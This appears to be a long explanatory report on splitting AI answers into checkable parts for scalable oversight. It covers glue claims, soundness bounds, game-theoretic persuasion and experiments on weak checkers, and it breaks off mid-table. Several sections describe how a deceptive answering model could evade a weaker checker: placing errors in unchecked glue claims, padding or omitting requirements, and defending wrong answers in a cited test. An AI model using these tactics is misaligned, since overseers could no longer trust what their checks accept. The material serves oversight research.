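# Who splits an answer into checkable parts: the model that answers or the party that checks

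## Splitting an answer so that a weaker checker can verify it

Decomposition-based verification means dividing an AI system's answer into short claims or steps and checking each one, instead of judging the answer as a whole. Researchers use it to fact-check long texts from language models and to grade mathematical reasoning. It is also common in proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output people can no longer check efficiently. The answering model, known as the prover in the literature on interactive proofs, may be wrong or deceptive. The checker is the weaker person, model or program that decides whether to accept the answer. The answering model, a separate model or the checker can decide where to divide the answer, and where it is divided affects which errors the checker can detect.

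### Why split an answer

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs, for each law on a list, whether the company broke it. An expert could verify the verdicts by reading all the records, but that would take a lot of time for one training label. Shorter answers also contain many claims. For *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had people divide 500 long-form answers into their smallest factual claims and counted 4,956, or nearly ten per answer.

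A short check is easier to carry out correctly than a long one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who must decide whether a claimed matrix product is right. Multiplying the matrices again is exact but tiring, and under the paper's assumed error rates, a reviewer who does so could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five short randomized tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time, lower that limit to 3.3% for the same total effort. However, a correct product must then pass all five tests, so its minimum chance of acceptance falls from 93.8% to 91.1%. These figures rest on assumptions about human effort, not on experiments with people, and if the long check is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets both error targets.

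How much splitting helps on real claims also depends on the conditions. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting claims before checking them raised accuracy on all five fact-checking benchmarks. The gain was 25.8 percentage points on scientific claims that pack several facts into a sentence, but only 0.2 points where most claims already stated a single fact. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a gain only when each part came with its own evidence, and splitting could make the verdicts worse when every part came with the same evidence. For research tasks that call for judgement, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that splitting is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, and that nobody yet knows how far this holds. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc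 recount, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### The parts and the claim that joins them

Checking by parts involves four jobs: answering, splitting, checking the parts, and combining the verdicts. One program may do several of these jobs, or each job may have its own program. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) scores the factual accuracy of text. Its decomposer extracts facts from an answer that another model wrote, a retriever finds evidence, a verifier labels each fact, and a formula turns the labels into a score.

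The split of an answer A is a list of parts c₁, …, cₙ. A part may be a claim, which is true or false on its own, or a step, which builds on earlier parts of a chain of reasoning. A split also carries a further assertion, that the parts together establish the answer:

(c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ) implies A.

This is the glue claim. Answers often leave it unstated, which makes it easy to forget that it can be false.

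Suppose a model says that a project fits a budget of 100,000 including tax, and gives four parts in support:

- c₁: staff cost 70,000;
- c₂: equipment costs 27,000;
- c₃: the sum is 97,000;
- c₄: 97,000 is under 100,000.

The checker compares c₁ with the payroll and c₂ with the supplier's quotation, then does the arithmetic. All four parts pass. But the quotation gives the equipment price before 20% tax. With tax, the equipment costs 32,400 and the project 102,400, so the answer is false. Checking the addition more carefully would not have helped, because the error lies in the assumption that these four parts settle a question about costs including tax.

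Safety engineers have a well-developed version of the glue claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how to structure the argument that a critical system, such as an aircraft, is safe. Each step supports a parent claim with subclaims and usually a "side-claim", and together these must entail the parent. When an argument goes through a system's hazards one at a time, the side-claim has to establish that the list contains every hazard and that the argument also considers them in combination. If the subclaims only make the parent likely, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is fallacious or some subclaims are missing.

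Both diagnoses fit the budget. We can say that the inference from pre-tax prices is bad, or that the list lacks a fifth part, c₅: "the 27,000 includes tax". A checker who has the quotation will reject c₅ once it is written down. On the second diagnosis, the split lacks coverage, meaning that something the answer asserts or depends on doesn't appear in any checked part. The glue claim is still needed after c₅ is added, because the longer list still assumes that staff and equipment are the only costs.

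Work on fact-checking uses some of the same words more narrowly. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) require extracted claims to have coverage, meaning that they capture all the verifiable information in the source text, and entailment, meaning that if the text is true, the claims must be true. The glue claim is the reverse implication, that if the parts are true, the answer must be true. A list of claims can do perfectly on both tests while the answer rests on a premise that its text never mentions.

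### Combining the verdicts

An aggregation rule turns the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. With c₅ on the list, four of the five budget parts pass. The rule "all must pass" rejects the answer, a majority rule accepts it, and a rule that reports the share of passing parts gives it 80%. Each rule suits some purpose. *CREDENCE* takes the majority label. Liu and colleagues report a share, which suits a biography, where one wrong date doesn't make the other facts wrong. The "all must pass" rule suits a conclusion that needs every one of its premises. *FineVerify* (2026) observes that a wrong answer to a search question with several requirements can meet many of them and fail others.

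Scoring by share also lets an answer score higher by making fewer claims, a weakness Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the budget example, deleting c₅ raises the score from 80% to 100% but leaves the project just as far over budget. The rule for using the checks' results can matter as much as the quality of the checking. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), the same scores from one small judge model gave results 10 percentage points worse than a simple majority vote under one rule and 6.7 points better under another.

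The procedure's reliability depends on two properties. Soundness limits how often the checker accepts a false answer, whatever the answering model does. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "soundness" in the logician's sense, for a valid argument with true premises.) Completeness sets a minimum for how often the checker accepts a true answer that the model presents honestly. A procedure needs both, since a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound but never accepts a true answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) combines the two by defining a prover as "checkable" if some verifier exists that the prover can always convince when its answer is correct, and that no adversarial proof can cause to accept a wrong one.

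With the original four-part budget, a checker that makes no mistakes and applies the strictest rule still accepts the false answer every time, so checking the parts alone provides little soundness. Longer lists improve coverage, but under "all must pass" they also give a true answer more chances to fail.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Soundness has to hold whatever the answering model does, which makes it much harder to show than a low error rate. An honest model's errors are scattered, some inside the parts and some between them. It might forget the tax on one project and misadd the figures on the next. Anyone with enough past answers can measure how many of these errors get past the checker, and the measurements can look very good. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors compared 410 claims extracted by a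 model with the 15 answers they came from, and found one claim that misstated its source and three claims missing.

Those are averages over ordinary text. A model that is trying to get its answer accepted can put a flaw where the checks don't reach, and if it also splits the answer, it can create such a place. The tax slip would then be deliberate. The model would state the equipment price in a form that matches the quotation and stop there. We can learn almost nothing about this case from the average error rate on honest answers, and the chance of catching the flaw can vary greatly with the split.

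Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran a small test of deliberate deception on 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer with a set of checkable subclaims, and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part. When Sonnet was given the correct answer and told to defend a wrong one, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when the instruction added that the checker was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, though the difference could be due to chance. These rates are fairly low, but they cover only two strategies, and soundness requires the checker to withstand every strategy. The same two models did worse on a harder exam with no instruction to deceive, where Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of the correct ones.

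### Who makes the split

Researchers have tried or proposed five main arrangements, and they differ in whom the checker has to trust.

The answering model can split its own answer into parts. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a model to do this because the usual shortcuts split answers badly. Splitting at blank lines, for example, tends to separate an equation from the sentence that introduces it. Better step boundaries help a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The checker gets parts that make sense by themselves, but it has to trust the answering model not to place the boundaries in a way that hides a flaw.

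A separate model can also extract the parts after the answer is finished, as in the fact-checking systems of Liu and colleagues and of Metropolitansky and Larson. The answering model then no longer controls the split directly, but it still chooses the wording that the extractor reads. The checker has to rely on the extractor to interpret the text correctly and include every part, even premises that the text doesn't state.

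A checker can keep the answering model from having any say in the split by writing a template (a list of parts or questions) before seeing the answer. In the budget example, one line of the template would ask for every price with tax included, which would expose the mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use a similar method in their example of a conference schedule. The organizer takes the proposed schedule and lists every requirement it must meet before questioning the model, so nothing the model says afterwards can change the checks. This approach relies on the checker's foresight, because a flaw that the list doesn't cover will pass.

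In the fourth arrangement, the model proposes a split and the checker tests how the parts fit. A comment under the online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* explains the appeal by distinguishing two versions of the "factored cognition" hypothesis, the idea that people can settle hard questions by answering easier ones. The strong version requires a person to find the right subquestions, while the weak version requires only that a good breakdown exists and that a person can verify it, including whether each answer follows from its subanswers. So the checker can use splits that it could never have devised. But it must recognise when an answer doesn't follow from its subanswers, and the weak version assumes that a person never approves a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers.

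Finally, an opposing model can attack the split. The idea comes from the debate proposal of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in which two models argue in front of a human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a form in which a weaker judge sees a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about it. In the budget case, a critic would point to the words "before tax" on the quotation, and the checker would have one fact to look up. The checker then doesn't have to search for the flaw, provided the critic can find it and reports it truthfully. Guan and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption, since debate needs one of the two models to be truthful and oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is.

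## How the choice of split changes the chance of catching an error

Suppose a checker has a complete list of the requirements an answer must meet, but cannot check them all with certainty. The chance of catching a false answer then depends on how many requirements are on the list, how many of them the answer violates, and who wrote the list.

### Random checks from a complete list

In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's conference example, the organizer checks a model's proposed schedule against J requirements. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap. The organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with records that the model can't change. A schedule with a conflict violates at least one requirement, so each draw has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it.

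A false answer therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − 1/J, and passes n independent draws with probability at most

(1 − 1/J)ⁿ.

Take a list of 20 requirements and a 5% limit on accepting a false answer. The checker needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means 59 passed checks. If the checker carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, and a botched check may pass anything, the chance of exposing the error in one draw falls from 5% to 4.5%, and the number of checks rises to 66. (These figures, and those below for a padded list and a ten-part answer, are this report's own calculations.)

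Checking errors do more harm to true answers than to false ones. If any error can make a true item look false, a true answer is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶⁶ chance, or about 0.1%, of passing all 66 checks.

Random draws are a poor method for a list this short, since 59 draws from 20 items repeat many of them. A checker who makes no mistakes could find any violation by checking each of the 20 items once. Random draws are much more useful when a false answer violates a large share of the list. If it violates k of the J items, each draw exposes it with probability k/J. If it violates half of them, five draws are enough to bring the chance of missing the error below the 5% limit.

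The matrix test described earlier works this way. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the checker picks a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. For matrices with 20 rows and columns, there are about a million such vectors, and at least half of them expose an error in C, even if only one entry is wrong.

### When the answering model writes the list

If the answering model writes the list for the schedule, it could keep the 20 requirements, one of which is false, and add 180 true ones that have little to do with conflicts. A random draw then hits the false item with probability 1/200, and reaching the 5% limit takes 598 passed checks. Checking the added items never catches the model in a lie, because they are all true. A checker who recognises them as padding can ignore them and draw from the original 20, but then the checker is in effect choosing the split.

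The model could also leave out the false item. The other 19 are true, so every check passes and the checker accepts the false answer. More checks can overcome padding, but here even checking the whole list doesn't help, because the false item isn't on it. A checker who still believes that the list is complete will stop after 59 passed checks and put the risk of accepting a false answer below 5%, when it is really 100%.

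This is why Zhang and colleagues have the organizer write the list before the dialogue begins. The organizer has already seen the schedule, but that does no harm here because a fixed rule produces the list for any schedule. The rule requires one availability check per session and two conflict checks per pair of sessions, which makes 100 requirements for ten sessions. Nobody has such a rule for a research report, and a list that the checker writes in advance can also have gaps.

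### Errors at random and errors by choice

Even a complete split has parts that are harder to check than others. Suppose an answer consists of nine steps and a glue claim. The checker misses an error in a step 5% of the time and an error in the glue claim 40% of the time. If an error is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places, the checker misses it with probability

(9 × 5% + 40%) / 10 = 8.5%.

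A model that can predict where the checker is weak will put the error in the glue claim, and the checker will miss it 40% of the time.

The average miss rate can fall a lot while the worst case stays the same. If better tools cut the miss rate on steps from 5% to 1%, the average falls to 4.9%, but an error deliberately placed where checking is weakest still gets through 40% of the time. The answering model can also lower the average without better checking by splitting its reasoning into 99 steps instead of nine. If an error is equally likely in each of the 100 places, the average miss rate is about 5.4%, and anyone who tracked only the average would conclude that the finer split was safer.

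Zhang and colleagues object to most model-based checkers because researchers usually report a checker's average accuracy, which can hide systematic weaknesses that a deceptive model could exploit, such as a preference for longer answers. Under their procedure, a model could serve as a checker only if a limit on its false passes held for every strategy the answering model might use.

### From passed checks to a verdict

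The procedure keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly (1 − 1/J for the schedule). Let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. The check as actually performed then passes a false claim with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence value by 1/q̄. The person accepts once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated rate of false acceptance, and rejects as soon as a check fails or if the budget of rounds runs out first. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20. With 20 requirements and perfect checking, each pass multiplies the value by about 1.05, so the value passes 20 at the 59th pass.

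The soundness theorem limits the probability of ever accepting a false claim to δ, whatever the model does. When the claim is false, each round multiplies the evidence value by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the value does not rise on average, like money in a bet with no positive expected gain. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bound holds even if the rounds are not independent and the model adapts its answers to everything that came before. The evidence value is not the probability that the claim is true, so a value of 20 does not mean the claim is 95% likely to be true.

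Only the second theorem, on completeness, depends on honesty. Under this theorem, the probability that the person accepts a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds needed, of the probability that the model gives an adequate response and the probability that the person checks it correctly. Each extra round adds another factor below 1, which lowers this minimum. The review must therefore be long enough to meet the soundness target and short enough to meet the completeness target. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with limits of 10% on false acceptance and 20% on false rejection, any review of two to eleven checks meets both.

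People who review an argument also want to follow up on whatever looks suspicious. But the model's earlier answers can steer those questions, so they have no guaranteed chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix follow-up questions with random ones. In each round, there is a fixed probability that the organizer asks about a randomly drawn requirement. Otherwise, the organizer can ask anything from the list. The model sees the question but not how the organizer chose it, so it can't answer carefully only when the question is random.

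The freedom to ask follow-up questions increases the number of checks needed. With 100 requirements, checks carried out correctly 90% of the time and a 5% limit on the chance of accepting a bad schedule, the organizer needs 332 passed checks if every question is random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are. A person with time for 20 rounds can't reach either number and would reject every schedule, good or bad. The follow-up questions may well find conflicts in practice, but the calculation leaves this out. The numbers are high mostly because of the 1/J bound itself, since a random question has only a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a single false item.

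### Several small checks or one large one

The matrix example also shows how narrow the case for small checks can be. An exact check of the whole product has no blind spot, so its chance of false acceptance is at most the chance that the person carries it out wrongly. Small checks have blind spots and leave the person less effort to spend on each, but their limits on false acceptance multiply from one check to the next.

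To meet the paper's targets of 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, the person must carry out the one large check correctly at least 95% of the time. Each of five small checks needs a higher reliability, about 98.9%. The small checks do better only because Zhang and colleagues assume they are much easier, with a mental load of at most 0.014 each, compared with 0.20 for the full multiplication. Even then, five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. Four leave a false-acceptance limit of 6.5%, and with six, a correct product is rejected too often. Greater expertise can remove the advantage by making the large check manageable. The example also doesn't show that conversation helps, since a person could run the same tests on a finished result without asking the model anything.

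### What the simulations measured

No people took part in the paper's experiments. Except for the two deception tests, the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (2026) and used the same exchange of subclaims and challenges between two models. Zhang and colleagues then compared the answers the checker accepted without revision with all the others.

On the 198 science questions, the checker's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was correct for two of three pairs of models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93.5% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. When GPT-5.4-mini checked the larger GPT-5.4, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. For a pair of Gemini models, the gap was under seven percentage points and could be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini was cautious, accepting only 4% of the wrong first answers but also only 54% of the correct ones.

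A stronger pair of models did better on the harder exam, where Haiku had accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 74% of GPT-5.5's correct first answers, but it still accepted 37% of the wrong ones.

These results don't test the theorems, because the checker didn't draw from a complete list or apply an evidence threshold, and it could accept an answer without asking any questions. *Trust but Verify* doesn't claim formal soundness, and notes that a model may miss flawed arguments when it works near the limit of its competence. The runs also never compared the answering model's subclaims with anyone else's list, so we can't tell from them how much the choice of split mattered.

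### Who should pick the facts to verify

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a speaker wants a request accepted whether or not it is justified, and the listener can verify only part of what the speaker says. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) give the example of a job applicant who describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one former boss. The employer could let the applicant choose the boss and hire only if the reference is strong enough. Or the employer could have the applicant report on both jobs, pick one boss at random, and hire only if that boss confirms the report.

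No rule can remove all mistakes. Suppose the employer wants someone who did well in both jobs. One applicant did, another did well only in the first job, and a third did well only in the second. Either weaker applicant can tell the same story as the strong one, and each has one former boss who would vouch for them. So whatever the employer does after hearing that story, it either rejects the strong applicant or accepts at least one of the others. The probabilities of a mistake for the three applicants always add up to at least 1.

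The better rule depends on what would justify the request. Suppose each job has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer wants a total of at least 1. If the applicant has to show one score of at least 2/3, the employer decides wrongly a sixth of the time, and no other rule has a lower error rate. With random checking, the employer is wrong a quarter of the time. Applicants' desire to show their higher score is useful here because a high score in either job counts towards the total.

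The result changes when the request depends on how two facts relate. Suppose a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony has ten equally likely versions, Glazer and Rubinstein's formulas imply that the judge makes an average of 5 wrong decisions in 100 cases by checking at random, and 9 under the best rule without randomness. If the lawyer instead argues that the testimonies agree, investigating one witness doesn't help, and the judge does best to reject every such request. A glue claim is also about how parts relate, so this comparison is more worrying for anyone who wants to check an answer one part at a time.

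In a later paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the same economists describe the randomness as a verification device. A speaker who doesn't know which claim the listener will check has a reason to be careful about all of them. Without the randomness, the unchecked part of the speaker's message has no value, since the speaker could be lying.

In their 2006 analysis, the speaker picks the evidence, but the listener can still limit errors by deciding in advance what will count. Each of five facts is equally likely to favour the speaker or not, and the speaker's request is justified if at least three do. The speaker can show only two. A listener who accepts any two favourable facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible situations. A better rule is to divide the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accept only two favourable facts from the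 same group. Any three favourable facts must include such a pair, so a speaker with a justified request can always succeed. A speaker with an unjustified request can succeed in 4 of the 32 situations, and no rule produces fewer errors.

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, by Glazer and Rubinstein, two opposed speakers each show the listener one fact, and the minimum error rate drops to 3 in 32. Adding an opponent helps only slightly, although the listener still sees no more than two facts.

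These error rates are averages over situations with known probabilities, whereas Zhang and colleagues' theorem limits the risk for each false claim separately. More importantly, the set of facts is fixed before the speaker says anything, so the speaker can influence which fact the listener sees but can't merge two facts or leave one out. The results therefore give some support for letting an answering model point to its best evidence within a split someone else has made, but not for letting it make the split.

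Under some conditions the speaker can safely have even more control. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) considers a job candidate whose reward rises in proportion to the employer's estimate of two skills added together. The candidate sets the odds of being tested on each skill, in proportion to how good they are at it. Someone with 60 points in mathematics and 30 in coding asks for the mathematics test with probability 2/3. If that test is given, the employer sees the 60 and works out the 30 from the odds. If the candidate asks for even odds instead, the mathematics test makes the total look like 120 and the coding test makes it look like 60. These average to the true total of 90, so the candidate gains nothing on average by lying. The method fails when each skill is worth more in combination with the other, and no rule then lets the employer fully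 learn both skills.

In a laboratory experiment, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*) had senders describe two hidden cards, numbered 1 to 9, to a receiver who wanted to accept only if the total was high enough. Receivers earned more when they could see one card than when they had only the sender's word, but their earnings did not differ significantly according to whether they or the sender chose the card. This is consistent with theory, in which the best outcome the receiver can achieve is the same in both cases.

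In an earlier version of the study by Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), with 192 participants, the behaviour behind those earnings depended on who chose the card to reveal. Among senders who claimed a high enough total, those who chose the card showed their higher one 96% of the time, and receivers saw a false claim about the visible card in under 4% of cases. When receivers chose, they checked the higher claim 65% of the time and found a false claim in 30% of cases. They caught many more lies but saw the sender's higher card less often.

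## Flaws between steps and in the unstated claim that joins them

In the nine-step example above, the error was either in one of the steps or in the unstated claim that joins them. Splitting an answer differently can move the same error from one to the other. The budget answer contains one mistake, treating a price before tax as a price with tax. Three ways of splitting the answer put that mistake in three different places.

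### One error in three places

Each split below supports the same false conclusion, that the project fits a budget of 100,000 including tax.

| Split | Parts | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1) The price of the equipment is 27,000. (2) With staff at 70,000 and the price of the equipment, tax included, at 27,000, the project costs 97,000. (3) 97,000 is under 100,000. | At the boundary between parts 1 and 2 |
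| B | (1) The supplier quotes 27,000, so the equipment costs 27,000 with tax. (2) Staff cost 70,000, so the project costs 97,000 with tax. (3) 97,000 is under 100,000. | Inside part 1 |
| C | (1) Staff cost 70,000. (2) The equipment costs 27,000 before tax. (3) The two figures add up to 97,000. (4) 97,000 is under 100,000. | In the glue claim |

The checker has the payroll and the supplier's quotation, and looks at each part separately. With split A, every part passes. The quotation does show a price of 27,000, and part 2 correctly adds up the figures it starts from. But "price" means the price before tax in part 1 and the price with tax in part 2. The checker doesn't compare the two parts, so it misses the difference.

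Split B puts both meanings into one part, so the checker can reject it after reading "before tax" on the quotation. With split C, every part passes again, even though the list includes the fact that the price excludes tax. Only someone who compares the four parts with the answer will notice that they aren't enough to establish it. Checking the parts separately catches the flaw in only one of the three splits, though the facts, documents and checker are the same.

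People who grade mathematical proofs step by step also need a rule for flaws between steps, because when a proof skips a case, no written step contains the mistake. The annotator instructions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult proofs, assign the error to the step that states the conclusion. If a proof has to cover all positive numbers but only deals with the whole ones, the annotator marks the conclusion about positive numbers as wrong, along with any later step that depends on it. Under this rule, a grader can't approve a conclusion just because the sentence before it is correct.

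### Meanings that change between steps

To find the error in split A, the checker has to compare what one step established with what the next step uses, including the unit, the date and any conditions. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) automates this kind of check for AI systems that turn conversations into stored memories. In Kwon's example, an agent hears that someone said Alice got a promotion that morning. The agent stores the memory that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and a later step uses that memory to grant her access.

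Kwon's tool compares the stored sentence with the sentence it came from. It flags a lost hedge, source, condition, date or negation, but doesn't check whether the claim is true. An optional check compares units, and catches a change from 1.2 million dollars to 1.2 million euros even when the rest of the sentence is the same.

The basic tool relies on word lists, which work much better for some losses than for others. On text that other researchers had annotated, the lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because English has far fewer ways to say "not" than to express uncertainty. On a smaller sample, a language model looking for the same signals raised the share found from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attributions.

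Kwon also wrote hedged and attributed phrases that the lists didn't cover, and added forty terms to catch them. The tool then found 92% of the phrases, up from 25%, but it found only 14% of a new set of similar phrases. A checker who saw only the 92% would have badly overestimated how well the tool protects against a writer who chooses the words.

Heavy rewording can also prevent the tool from identifying which source sentence a memory came from. The tool then labels the memory "uncheckable" rather than passing it. This distinction matters for any comparison across a step boundary, because "found no difference" and "couldn't compare" are easy to record as the same result.

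The same name can also refer to different people in different claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) includes a biography of Dick Hanley, written by Llama-2-13b-chat, that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer, and the death year to another Dick Hanley, who worked in American football. FActScore, which splits a text into short facts and reports the share supported by a source such as Wikipedia, gives the biography 100%.

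Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people, and had five models write biographies from search results that could cover more than one of those people. Four of the five tended to merge different people into one, though nobody had asked them to mislead. These are old models, and newer ones may do this less, but the scoring method would miss the mistake whichever model made it.

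Chiang and Lee address this by grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finding the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checking the whole group against that page alone. This lowers the score of a biography of the explorer John Hemming that mixes in facts about two other people from 100% to 71%. More elaborate scoring doesn't necessarily help. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) models how sources support or contradict each claim and each other, but includes no links between claims.

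### Answers that the steps don't support

*SymStep* (2026) describes a logic puzzle about the jobs and drinks of three people. A model gets every step right, including that Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher, but its final answer swaps their jobs. The method in *SymStep* keeps a record of everything established so far and compares each new statement with it. A program can do this for puzzles because each statement is only about whether a person has some property.

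Split C of the budget would pass such a test, because nothing in it contradicts anything else. If the tax on equipment were 11%, the project would cost 99,970 and the answer would be true. So the parts are consistent with the answer but don't establish it. A better test of a glue claim is to look for a case where all the parts are true but the answer is false. A tax rate of 20% is such a case, and the checker would know to ask what the rate is.

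### Missing cases and missing facts

Such a situation is harder to find when nothing in the answer hints at it. Suppose the 27,000 did include tax, but the project also needs a software licence for 4,000, which the answer never mentions, so the real cost is 101,000. Every figure in the answer is right and every unit matches, so the checker won't find the licence by reading more closely. The checker has to look for missing costs elsewhere, such as in the accounts of a similar project.

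Even a checker with the full source can miss an omission, because fact-checking usually starts from the answer and tests whether the source supports each claim. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source and look for important facts missing from the answer. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that are factually correct but omit key information from the full story, which leads readers to interpret the story differently. Someone still has to decide which missing facts are important, since every preview leaves out most of the article.

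### Steps that are too large

A checker can still miss an error that lies entirely inside one part if the part is big enough. Suppose the model gives the whole budget as a single step: "The payroll puts staff at 70,000 and the supplier quotes 27,000 for equipment, so the project costs 97,000 including tax and leaves 3,000 to spare." The checker can confirm both figures, the addition and the subtraction. But it gives a single verdict on the whole step, so with those four details correct, it may miss the wrong assumption that the total includes tax.

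*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) proposes rewriting each step of a proof in finer detail, with the same conclusion, and suspecting a gap if the attempt fails. Expanding the budget in the same way would require a line saying that the quoted 27,000 includes tax, but the quotation contradicts that.

A checker's expanded version of a step has to follow the original reasoning. Otherwise a capable checker might reach the conclusion by another route and approve a step that doesn't prove the conclusion. A weak checker may also be unable to expand a step that is correct but difficult, so a failed attempt doesn't prove there is an error.

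### Judges who saw one step each

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by the research organisation Ought in 2020, reports the experiment by Saunders and colleagues mentioned earlier. The experiment shows how people cope with missing evidence and large steps when they see only one part of an argument.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. A different expert added quotations that counted against each step.

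Each judge received one step and didn't see the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and tested the glue claim directly, by estimating how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their estimates into one score. They counted the main claim as true only if every step scored above a threshold. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each.

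Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the split arguments and the most favourable settings, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings gave much worse results. When each step was scored by its 25th-percentile estimate and the threshold was 50%, the procedure accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, it was right 55% of the time.

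The results depended so heavily on the settings because different judges gave very different estimates for the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. A rule based on averages would therefore accept many false claims. A rule based on the lowest estimates catches more of them, but a single skeptical judge can cause a true claim to be rejected, and each extra step adds to that risk.

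Ought found two reasons why the nine false claims got through. In eight cases, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight cases, individual steps were too complex. Seven cases had both problems.

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement with the politics. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a missing connection is hard to show with a quotation.

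In another argument, one expert quoted the words "kids" and "brats" to show that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but not from any short passage that the other expert could quote. The words changed meaning out of context, much as "price" did in split A.

We can't tell from the experiment how much of the trouble came from splitting. No group of judges read the longer arguments whole, and the results don't show a clear difference between the longer arguments and simpler one-step arguments. The people who wrote the claims also wrote the arguments for them, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Ought suggested simpler steps, and rebuttals that could state an objection directly, but had not yet tested either.

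### True events in a false order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested texts that tell only true events but in a misleading order. In their example, Mike hits Amy, the two break up, and Amy then goes to the cinema with John. A version that begins with the cinema trip suggests that Mike hit Amy because of the trip. A checker who looks up the three events one by one will find all of them in the source.

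The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 instances, 637 based on books and 666 on television scripts. Each starts with a source text, about 4,200 words on average, and a correct summary of about 260 words. The language model GPT-4o mini divided the summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events by computer, and the model then wrote them up as a coherent story in the new order.

Every summary has four false versions, with 80–90% of event pairs in the wrong order at the easy level, 55–65% at medium, 30–40% at hard and 5–15% at extreme. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so an extreme version has between three and six in the wrong order. The benchmark also contains rewritten versions of every text, some with flashbacks, which change the order in which events are told but not the order in which they happened. A checker therefore can't rely on sentence order.

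Human annotators checked 50 instances, which contained 200 false stories in total. Depending on the difficulty level, they found that 96–100% of the stories had changed in meaning, 98–100% kept the events intact, and 94–98% read smoothly.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how well existing evaluators separated the correct texts from the false ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 50%.

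| Evaluator | What it compares with the source | Easy | Extreme | Average |
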